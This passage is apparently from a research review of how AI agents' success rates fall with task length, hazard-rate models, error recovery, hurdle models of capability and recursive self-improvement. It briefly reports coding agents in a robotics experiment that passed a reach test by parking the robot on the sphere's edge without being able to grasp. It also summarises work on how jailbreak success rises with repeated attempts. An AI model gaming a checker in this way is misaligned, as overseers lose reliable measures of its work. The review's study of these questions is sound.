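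Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed this hypothesis in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He called the 50% time horizon the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. He used METR's early 2025 results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. He drew an exponential curve through the success rates of six agents and judged by eye that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. A constant hazard rate also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error.

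Ord took the good fit as evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Such a chain would produce an exponential curve if the chance of failing a subtask depended only on its length. The predicted chance of success would then be the same whether we treat an hour's work as one 60-minute task or as six 10-minute ones.

He also took the fit as a sign that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, which doesn't follow. If an agent repaired half of its mistakes, wherever in the task they occurred, its hazard rate would be half as high but still constant, so the curve would still be exponential.

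Human success fell more slowly than the model predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of those that took 12. With a constant hazard rate, the second figure should have been 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that halves the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of each time it grows by 1.5 hours.)

### A hazard rate that seems to fall

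In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard formula for survival data, and updated the results in February. The formula is

P(success) = exp(−(λt)^k)

where t is the length of the task. The number λ sets how quickly success falls overall, and k sets how the hazard rate changes with length. It is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

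All of Hamilton's fitted values of k were below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives them as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

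Better models mainly had a lower λ, while k hardly changed over time. Halving λ doubles the time horizon at every success rate, which agrees with METR's 2025 finding that the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at nearly the same pace (every 212 and 213 days). Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because its λ was about the same as that of humans, but its k was still typical of AI agents.

The table compares three values of k for someone, or something, that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

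| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| Length completed 99% of the time | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

A lower k raises the agent's success rate on tasks longer than an hour and lowers it on shorter ones. At k = 0.6 the agent completes 20% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%, but its 99% horizon is 3 seconds instead of 52. If progress continues to come from a lower λ, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about ten doublings after the 50% horizon does, compared with six under a constant hazard rate.

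These figures for very short tasks are extrapolations. At the human value of k, the 99% horizon is a twenty-fifth of a second, which is too short for a person to do anything. According to Ord, METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that nobody knows which is right. The length of task that agents can complete with high reliability is therefore very uncertain.

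### Why the hazard can fall without any improvement

Each point on METR's curve comes from a different set of tasks, not from observing agents fail at different points in the same task. Some tasks are harder per minute of human time than others, and Ord noted in a footnote in 2025 that this could make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it were constant within every task. A falling hazard rate on this curve therefore does not necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

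Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 5 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 97% | 59% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 13% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 76% | 2% | 39% |
| 4 hours | 57% | 0.02% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 33% | practically zero | 16% |

The first hour of task length halves the average success rate. The second lowers it by only 22%, and each hour after the fourth lowers it by 13%. The decline slows even though the agent hasn't changed, because it fails nearly all the hard tasks that last two hours or more, and making tasks longer still can only reduce its success on the easy ones. A Weibull curve through the averages for 15 minutes and 4 hours has a k of 0.58, close to what Hamilton found for some of the real agents.

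Zhao shows that this applies beyond the example. A mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate could produce any Weibull curve with k at or below 1, and any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Tasks whose hazard rate rises as the agent works could also produce these curves, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. We therefore could not tell which of the three possibilities is correct from the curve alone, however precisely we measured it.

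The low human k could have a similar cause. METR's human data combine people of different ability, and Ord pointed out that a mixture of people would produce a slowly falling curve just as a mixture of tasks does.

### What repeated runs reveal

Running an agent on the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. If the hazard rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally hard two-hour task, since both require two hours without a fatal mistake. This also holds for averages over easy and hard tasks. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice on 76% of easy one-hour tasks and 2% of hard ones. The average is 39%, the same as for a single run at two hours. If the hazard rate changed during a task, two successes would instead be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long if the rate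 fell, or less than twice as long if it rose.

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the older release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for the five leading models, which included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed on two tasks of the same length as on one task 1.2 times as long. In the newer release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

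This does not mean that agents get worse as they work. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, two runs would both succeed exactly as often as a single run does, and the test would show an extremely steep rise in the hazard rate. METR's data partly fit this pattern. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who observed that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So an agent's failures come partly from lasting difficulties with particular tasks, such as a missing skill, and not only from bad luck at some step.

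Zhao's reading of the test also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. If so, a model should be equally likely to fail at the first subtask whether the task is short or long. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models on tasks of four lengths, gives a reason to doubt this. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of attempts at short tasks and 25% of attempts at very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 2% and 11%.

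The paper attributes this to positive correlation between errors at different steps, but such correlation should make agents finish more often than the product rule predicts, because it concentrates the errors in fewer attempts. It seems more likely that the long tasks were harder from the start. The comparison with the product rule was mixed. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks, so the rule predicts that it would complete 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22%. Across all ten models, however, the average fell only from 76% to 51%, while the rule applied to the short-task average predicts 34%. Differences between the models could explain part of this gap.

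### Retrying until one attempt works

Mixtures also explain a power law that appears when a model gets many attempts at a problem and needs to succeed only once. If its chance on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of m attempts fail is

(1 − p)^m

This falls exponentially as m grows. But two groups of researchers found slower improvement when they averaged results over many problems. One group had models solve mathematics problems, and the other tried to jailbreak models, or get them to comply with harmful requests they are trained to refuse. In both cases, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. When the success rate is high, this logarithm is close to the share of problems still unsolved.

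In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reexamined the individual results for 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests. Each one followed an exponential, as the formula predicts. The average followed a power law because a few problems had such a small p that they remained unsolved after very many attempts.

For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the share still unsolved after m attempts is 1/(m + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If p were 50% for every problem, only 0.2% would be unsolved after 9 attempts. In general, if the number of problems with a very small p is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls as m^−b. The exponent b therefore depends on how common nearly impossible problems are, not on how many steps each problem has.

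Llama 3 8B is an exception that supports this account. It complied with every harmful request within the attempts the researchers allowed, so none of the requests was nearly impossible for it, and its curve fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the spread of p to forecast the exponent from small samples. In tests on artificial data, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages.

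In METR's data, most successes on the longest tasks come from the easy ones. After many attempts, most of the remaining failures are on hard problems. Both curves flatten because each averages easy and hard cases together.

### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

None of these curves shows directly whether one step affects the next. To test this, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that required no planning or knowledge. The model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it saw one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

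Sinha and colleagues had Qwen3 and Gemma3 models keep a running total over many turns. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. They also scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the task went on, so the chance of an error was not constant.

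The growing length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length had an effect. It fell further as they inserted more errors. They call the effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models learn in training to continue a text in the same way it began.

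Larger models coped better with long histories but not with errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer, however, were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to answer correctly instead of continuing a pattern of errors, or that the models may have ignored their earlier answers, which their written reasoning never mentioned. Leading models now generally reason this way, so although the experiment is evidence that steps can depend on one another, it is weaker evidence that they do in current agents.

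The task is also unusual in that a wrong total does not make the next addition harder, whereas an early mistake in real work may change everything that follows. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the attempt failed. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since an agent may also repeat itself because it can't find another approach.

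Later work found similar effects in other settings. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) altered the earlier parts of long answers and found that adding errors lowered later accuracy more than removing errors raised it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to issue a command to a software tool after seeing the same command fail. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, though they had never chosen it before seeing it fail. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the record, and the error message made little difference.

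The type of step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that they could keep adding one to a counter over stretches where the running total had gone wrong.

If errors in the record cause more errors, one remedy is to delete them. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but their task needs nothing from earlier turns except the latest total. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) found that cleaning the record could do harm when an agent's mistakes had lasting consequences. An agent that has saved a faulty file, for example, needs to know that it did so.

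*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a hazard rate that rises during a task, but its figures are hard to interpret. It projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 61% per step, although 0.61 to the eighth power is only 2%. Averaging over systems with very different reliabilities could produce the 42%, which would be another case of a mixture.

### Mistakes that agents repair

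The product rule assumes that one mistake ruins the result. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this assumption by inserting an error partway through a model's written reasoning and letting the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error 45% of the time, corrected the error 27% of the time, and followed it to a wrong answer the other 28%.

Agents repair many of their own mistakes too. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts at computer tasks. Agents recovered without help from 55% of errors in tasks such as editing documents and spreadsheets, usually within two steps, and from 33% in a separate set of web tasks.

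Recovering from errors can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of steps and any unrepaired mistake causes the task to fail. Without repairs, it would complete half of all 14-step tasks. If it repaired 55% of its mistakes, it could complete half of all 30-step tasks. Duan and colleagues compared three models. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. Under the same assumptions, that difference would lengthen the 50% horizon by almost 60%, even if the newer model made just as many mistakes.

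Recoveries do not seem to be independent. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another possibility is that some types of error are easier to repair, so an agent that recovered from one would be likely to recover from the same type again even if it reused nothing.

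Recovering from only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. One unrepaired error was usually enough to fail the task, much as in a chain, though agents still succeeded about a fifth of the time. The comparison doesn't measure how much the repairs themselves helped, because tasks on which an agent can repair every error are probably easier to begin with.

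Models may not keep benefiting from error recovery as they improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as a failed test. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but deeper ones that are harder for them to find. If so, a larger share of the errors that remain as models improve will be ones that end an attempt.

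## Where does independence between hurdles fail in training?

An agent's earlier mistakes can make its later ones more likely. The skills that a model acquires in training are also linked, and in more ways. Hurdle models multiply probabilities as if the hurdles were independent, an assumption that Davidson himself doubted. Depending on the link, the rise in capability can come earlier or later than these models predict, and it can be steeper or more gradual.

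### One cause behind many skills

Suppose a capability needs five skills, and a training run acquires each one half the time. If the skills are independent, 3% of runs acquire all five (0.5⁵). Now suppose that half the runs use good data and acquire each skill with probability 0.9, while the other half use poor data and acquire each with probability 0.1. Half of all runs still acquire any given skill, but 30% acquire all five and another 30% acquire none. A larger network or more compute could have the same effect as the good data.

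Multiplying the probabilities still works within each group. A run with good data has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of acquiring all five skills. Multiplying averages taken over both groups causes the error, which makes the forecast ten times too low in this case.

A shared cause also changes the shape of the curve. The table shows the earlier chain of five hurdles, each cleared at a rate of 0.1 a year. In the last column, half the projects clear every hurdle at 0.18 a year and half at 0.02, so the average rate is still 0.1.

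| Year | Finished, same rate for all | Finished, fast and slow projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.017% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 0.37% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 15% |
| 50 | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 97% | 53% |

The rise starts earlier because the fast projects clear every hurdle quickly, then flattens because the remaining projects are slow at all of them. On logarithmic axes, the slope at year 20 is 2.3 instead of 3.4, so the chain appears to have fewer hurdles than it does.

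Evidence for shared causes comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks and found that a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data came from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so it adds little independent support. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used other data and found that one factor explained almost 70%.

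How much the first component explains depends on the choice of tests. On the cognitive tasks in *CogBattery* (2026), it explained only 39% of the variation, and the analysis supported a second dimension. The first component had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of the parameter count, as we would expect if scale were a shared cause, though larger models may also have had better data.

A common factor can also arise without any link between skills. Height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so their scores would be correlated even if developers had taught them every skill separately. Before Zhu removed the trend over time, the leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common. Afterward it accounted for about 60%, so release date explains some of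 the common factor but not most of it.

A single factor does not fully explain models' scores either. Zhu tried to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. With the linear methods that worked best, several factors predicted slightly better than one, but with methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better.

The common factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Training aimed at reasoning might have improved some skills much more than others. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

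These studies compare finished models. They show that a model that scores high on one benchmark usually scores high on others, so multiplying average success rates is unreliable. They don't show that a model acquires its skills at the same moment during a single training run.

### Skills that make other skills easier

Sometimes the shared cause is something the model has already learned. When Lubana and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language they had invented, its scores on several tasks rose soon after it learned which words could go together. Under their definition, a sudden improvement counts as emergence only if several tasks improve together and the model has just acquired some structure that those tasks depend on.

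*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether learning some skills speeds up learning another. The researchers trained a small network on three puzzles at once, using strings of 32 ones and zeros. The network had to determine whether the number of ones was odd in the first two digits (the first puzzle), the next two (the second) and all four together (the third). A network that can solve the first two puzzles needs only to combine their answers to solve the third.

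The network started making rapid progress on the third puzzle as soon as it had mastered the other two. That timing could have arisen just because four-digit puzzles take longer to learn, so Liu and colleagues replaced the third puzzle with one about four unrelated digits. The network took much longer to learn that one. The algebra experiment by Todd and colleagues didn't include a control like this.

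A prerequisite of this kind can turn a hard hurdle into an easy one. Suppose a capability requires three skills, and a model has a 10% chance of having learned each by some early point in training. If it learns them independently, its chance of having all three is 0.1% and grows as the cube of training time. If the third skill comes almost immediately after the other two, the chance is 1% and grows as the square, so the capability arrives earlier but rises less steeply.

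A prerequisite that only imposes an order, without making the next skill any easier, delays the rise but leaves the exponent the same.

Liu and colleagues also simulated larger networks of dependent skills. In one simulation, the first skill in a chain was the rarest in the data and the last was the most common, yet the skills still developed in order of dependence. In another, some skills required only one of two earlier skills, and the skill at the end of the network was no longer the last to finish developing. The simulations show how such links would affect learning if they existed. Finding the links in a real language model from its training curves is much harder, and Liu and colleagues leave that problem open.

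A network can also learn skills one after another when they have no logical connection. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two unrelated puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The rare puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the roughly ten times they expected, and most of the progress on it came after the network had mastered the common one.

They attribute this to the training algorithm. Many algorithms rescale each update so that its size depends less on the strength of the error signal. While the network still makes errors on the common puzzle, those errors determine the direction of nearly every update. Once those errors are gone, the weak signal from the rare puzzle produces updates of nearly full size.

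This partly offsets the slowdown in the quantization account, where each new skill takes longer to learn than the last because it is rarer. In the extreme case, every skill takes the same time to learn. With α = 0.3, ten times as much training would cut the remaining loss by 50% instead of 41%. On a version of the parity puzzles used by Michaud and colleagues, the best-performing training settings gave results between the two predictions. Even in the extreme case, the number of skills grows only at a constant rate, so this link does not produce a steep rise.

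### Learning from rare successes

During pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the model may receive a single reward at the end of a long attempt. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a million.

Many reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt the same problem several times and then reinforce the behavior in the better attempts. If every attempt fails, a reward based only on the final result is the same for all of them, so it gives no basis for preferring one over another. With eight attempts at the 20-step task, the chance of at least one success is 9% when each step is 80% reliable and 65% when each is 90% reliable. The more reliable model therefore also tends to have more successes to learn from.

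This is enough to produce a slow start and a steep rise. Suppose each success raises the reliability of every step by 0.05 percentage points. The model then needs 100 successes for each five-point improvement, but the number of attempts this takes falls quickly:

| Reliability per step | Attempts needed | Success on the whole task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% to 85% | 5,000 | 1% to 4% |
| 85% to 90% | 1,500 | 4% to 12% |
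| 90% to 95% | 500 | 12% to 36% |

In practice, each success would probably teach the model less as its errors became rarer, which would slow the last part of the rise. But the long flat stretch at the start doesn't require any single step to be hard.

A curriculum shortens the flat stretch by starting with easier or shorter tasks. With an 80% chance of success at each step, a model completes a 5-step task about a third of the time, or once in about three attempts. If the 20-step task can be divided into four such parts, the model needs about 12 attempts to succeed once at each part, compared with 87 to succeed once at the whole task. The total is smaller because the attempts needed for each part are added rather than multiplied.

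In the algebra experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on single operations acted as an extreme curriculum for longer chains. Rewards for individual steps also help, because an attempt with 16 correct steps out of 20 can still teach the model something. Both methods make the rise earlier and more gradual, but they require someone to divide the task into parts and check each one.

But rewarding each step does not help with steps the system never reaches. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, by a different Wang (2026), gives an example in which AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot and tested the changes. The agents were improving a program instead of training a neural network, but they too had to learn from failed attempts.

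The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about 15 steps. Although the testing software judged every step separately, the robot never completed the task in 123 rounds of improvement. Later in the experiment, when the robot was working on three tasks, more than half of its attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step and almost none reached the fifth. Nearly all the changes that passed the tests were to perception, which the first step depended on.

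Wang explains this with a formula for how much an improvement to one step is worth:

gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × improvement in the step × chance of finishing afterwards

If the robot reaches the grasping step in 10% of attempts and finishes 30% of the attempts in which it grasps the object, making the grasp 20 percentage points more reliable would raise overall success by only 0.6 points. The agents would also have little to learn from, because only 10% of attempts would test the grasp. They did find a better grasp in round 118. It worked in new scenes and on a task they had not practised, but the robot completed none of its tasks in the next five rounds.

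Wang calls this "frontier lock". It contradicts the assumption that a project can work on all its hurdles at once, each at its own rate, because the rate of progress on later steps depended on success at earlier ones. If the first steps had become reliable, the agents would have had far more evidence about the later ones, and progress might have sped up sharply. The robot never became reliable at the first steps, so the experiment does not show whether this would have happened.

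It was also a single run without a comparison group, and it faced obstacles besides rare successes. The robot's image models could find shelves but could not identify the top one. A model that processes both images and language identified the right shelf in all four pictures that Wang tried, but the agents did not consider switching to that kind of model until a person suggested it. People also made 113 repairs to the testing software and the agents' instructions and records, about twice the number of changes that the agents got accepted.

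One of the faults shows a risk of rewarding individual steps. The testing software counted an object as within reach if it lay inside a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agents wrote code that parked the robot so that the object was almost exactly on the sphere's edge. The robot passed that step hundreds of times this way but then could not grasp the object.

Wang suggests starting some tests partway through the task, beyond the step where the robot gets stuck. This is easy in a simulator and would give the agents evidence about later steps, but Wang has not tested it.

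### Effort aimed at known weaknesses

AI developers look for what their models do badly and try to fix it, so the rates at which they clear hurdles change over time and depend on which hurdles remain. Mutations, by contrast, happen whether or not a cell still needs them to become cancerous.

Suppose five teams each work on a different hurdle and clear it at a rate of 0.1 a year. If each team stops when it has cleared its own hurdle, clearing all five takes 23 years on average. If teams that finish join the others and speed them up in proportion to the number of teams, it takes 10 years on average. Early on, the chance that all five have been cleared still grows as the fifth power of time, but it is 26 times as high as when the teams work separately. The finishing times also vary less relative to their average, which makes the rise somewhat steeper. The proportional speedup is optimistic,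 since doubling the number of people on a problem rarely doubles the speed of progress.

Effort only helps if it addresses the right problem. At the start of the robotics experiment, the agents kept changing how the robot chose among the objects it could see, but the mustard and mayonnaise were outside the cameras' view. After people corrected the testing software to report the real cause, the agents asked for a model that could choose new viewpoints, found a fault in it and built a search routine around it. By round 16 the robot was looking around for objects it couldn't see. A constant rate cannot describe this hurdle because it was almost impossible to clear until the diagnosis was right and fairly easy afterwards.

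Developers can also train a model for the test instead of the ability it is meant to measure. Krakauer says that AI companies optimise their models against known benchmarks, though he doesn't measure how much. If they do, a score may rise steeply because developers started working on that benchmark. The model could still fail at a job that also requires abilities nobody measures.

### Gains in one skill and losses in another

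The standard hurdle model assumes that a hurdle stays cleared. Training can break this assumption because many skills depend on the same parameters, so an update that improves one skill may damage another.

Wang and colleagues argue that this follows from reinforcement learning's goal of raising the average reward. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 10% of the time. Training that changes these rates to 95% and zero raises the average from 30% to 47.5%, so it counts as an improvement. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

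A drop in one skill matters more when a task needs several skills together. A model with three skills at 80% completes a task that needs all three 51% of the time. If training raises two of them to 98% and lowers the third to 50%, their average rises to 82% but success on the task falls to 48%.

If a model can lose skills as well as gain them, more training may not be enough for it to have them all at once. Suppose a model loses each of five skills as fast as it regains it, independently of the others. In the long run it has each skill half the time, so its chance of having all five starts to rise in the usual way but levels off at 3%.

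The robotics experiment had a similar problem. In round 36 the agents found a method for identifying the top shelf. The method passed every test but later stopped working as the robot's programs and viewpoints changed.

Skills can also slow each other down. Liu and colleagues trained networks to calculate the squares of two numbers, one of which was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, an ordinary network took at least twice as long to learn to square that number as the other. When they split the network into two separate parts, one for each number, it learned both in about the same time in most runs. The split worked because they knew in advance which skills to separate. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's skills, or a way to assign each one its own part of the network.

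### AI that speeds up AI research

Hurdles are also linked across models if AI helps researchers find better training methods, because each advance then speeds up later ones. This feedback happens through research, unlike the feedback from a single model learning from its own successes.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A. If developers can reach the same level of capability with half as much training compute, A has doubled. A simple version of their model is

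dA/dt = A^ε

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. The exponent ε measures how much that speed changes as algorithms get better, including the effect of the more capable AI they make possible. If ε is 0.5, for example, a 1% increase in A makes further improvement 0.5% faster.

When ε equals 1, growth is exponential. When ε is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and A would reach infinity in a finite time if nothing intervened. When ε is below 1, A eventually grows as a power of time with exponent 1/(1 − ε), which is six when ε = 5/6. A feedback loop with no hurdles can therefore produce the same sixth-power curve as six hard steps, although here the curve describes a level of efficiency rather than a probability.

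Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms of three quantities that researchers can try to measure. The product of the three must be greater than 1.

- The first is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes this ratio 1.
- The second is the increase in research effort for each extra point of AI capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.
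- The third is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5.

For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain in research productivity over the same 16 points.

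The 9% figure may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely exaggerated. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster engineers don't provide. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's contribution to research matches that share, a fourfold gain in labour would raise total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

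The loop may also be closer to the threshold than the calculation suggests. The 9% is an average, and AI probably helped researchers much more over the last few points than over the first. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to 7%, and even the 9% average would exceed it.

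Cunningham and colleagues cite AI companies' own reports, which all show AI contributing more to research. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

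None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms improve. More lines of code do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and good decisions have little effect if experiments are the bottleneck. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI its researchers use, not what they gain from it. It may even be evidence against a self-sustaining loop, because if research effort is growing much faster than before and progress continues at the same rate, each unit of effort yields less. The reports are good evidence that feedback exists and is growing, but they don't show that it can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it probably cannot yet but may soon. Reasonable changes to their assumptions reverse the result, so the possibility that it may soon deserves as much weight as the judgment that it probably cannot yet.

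Feedback would also speed up progress through a chain of hurdles. Suppose researchers must clear five hurdles in order, starting at a rate of 0.1 a year, and each success doubles the rate for the next hurdle. The average time to clear all five falls from 50 years to about 19. On average, the first hurdle takes 10 of those years and the last takes less than eight months. Observers would see a long period of little progress followed by a burst of breakthroughs.

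If AI cannot help with the last hurdle, and the rate of clearing it stays at 0.1 a year, the average total rises to 29 years. Researchers still clear the third and fourth hurdles in a burst, within about four years, but then wait another ten for the fifth, so the burst ends before the capability appears.

Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts" in training efficiency. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would reduce total compute by 45%. Even if it needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient as before. Further progress would then depend on the process that AI cannot improve.

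Computing power could also be a bottleneck. Some improvements in algorithms work only in very large training runs, so finding them sooner would not help until developers had enough compute to use them. Experiments need compute too. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI produced many more ideas to test, those ideas might have to wait for compute.

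Acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. To improve algorithms, AI mainly needs to be good at work such as coding and optimisation, where a program can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these areas than across all useful work. Abilities that are harder to check might improve much more slowly. A capability that depends on both kinds would arrive only when the slower abilities had improved enough.

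### Effects on the curve

The table compares each link with independent hurdles that have the same average rates. The effects on steepness apply to the main part of the rise. Several links can act at once, so their effects may partly cancel out.

| Link | When the rise comes | Steepness | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared causes, such as scale or data | Earlier for strong runs, later for weak ones | Flatter on average | Common factors across benchmarks, partly due to release date |
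| Prerequisites that make the next skill easy | Earlier | Flatter, with fewer hard hurdles | Controlled experiment on a small network |
| Reward only at the end of a task | Later | Steeper | Follows from the product rule, with indirect support from one robotics experiment |
| Curricula and rewards for steps | Earlier | Flatter | Models trained on single operations later solved longer chains |
| Effort aimed at known weaknesses | Earlier if the diagnosis is right | Somewhat steeper | Mostly individual examples |
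| Interference between skills | Later, or never | Flatter, sometimes with a ceiling | Algebra puzzles and small networks |
| AI that helps with research | Earlier | Steeper | Company reports and one rough calculation |
| Work that AI cannot speed up | Later than with unrestricted feedback | Flatter after an initial burst | Economic models, with little direct measurement |

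## How are these models fitted, and can the data tell them apart?

Shared causes, easy prerequisites and redirected effort all change how steeply capability rises, so a slope measured from data reflects them as well as the number of hurdles. Researchers have estimated the number from the slope since the 1950s anyway. In the hurdle model, the hazard rate h is proportional to the elapsed time t raised to the power n − 1. Taking logarithms gives

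log h = log C + (n − 1) · log t

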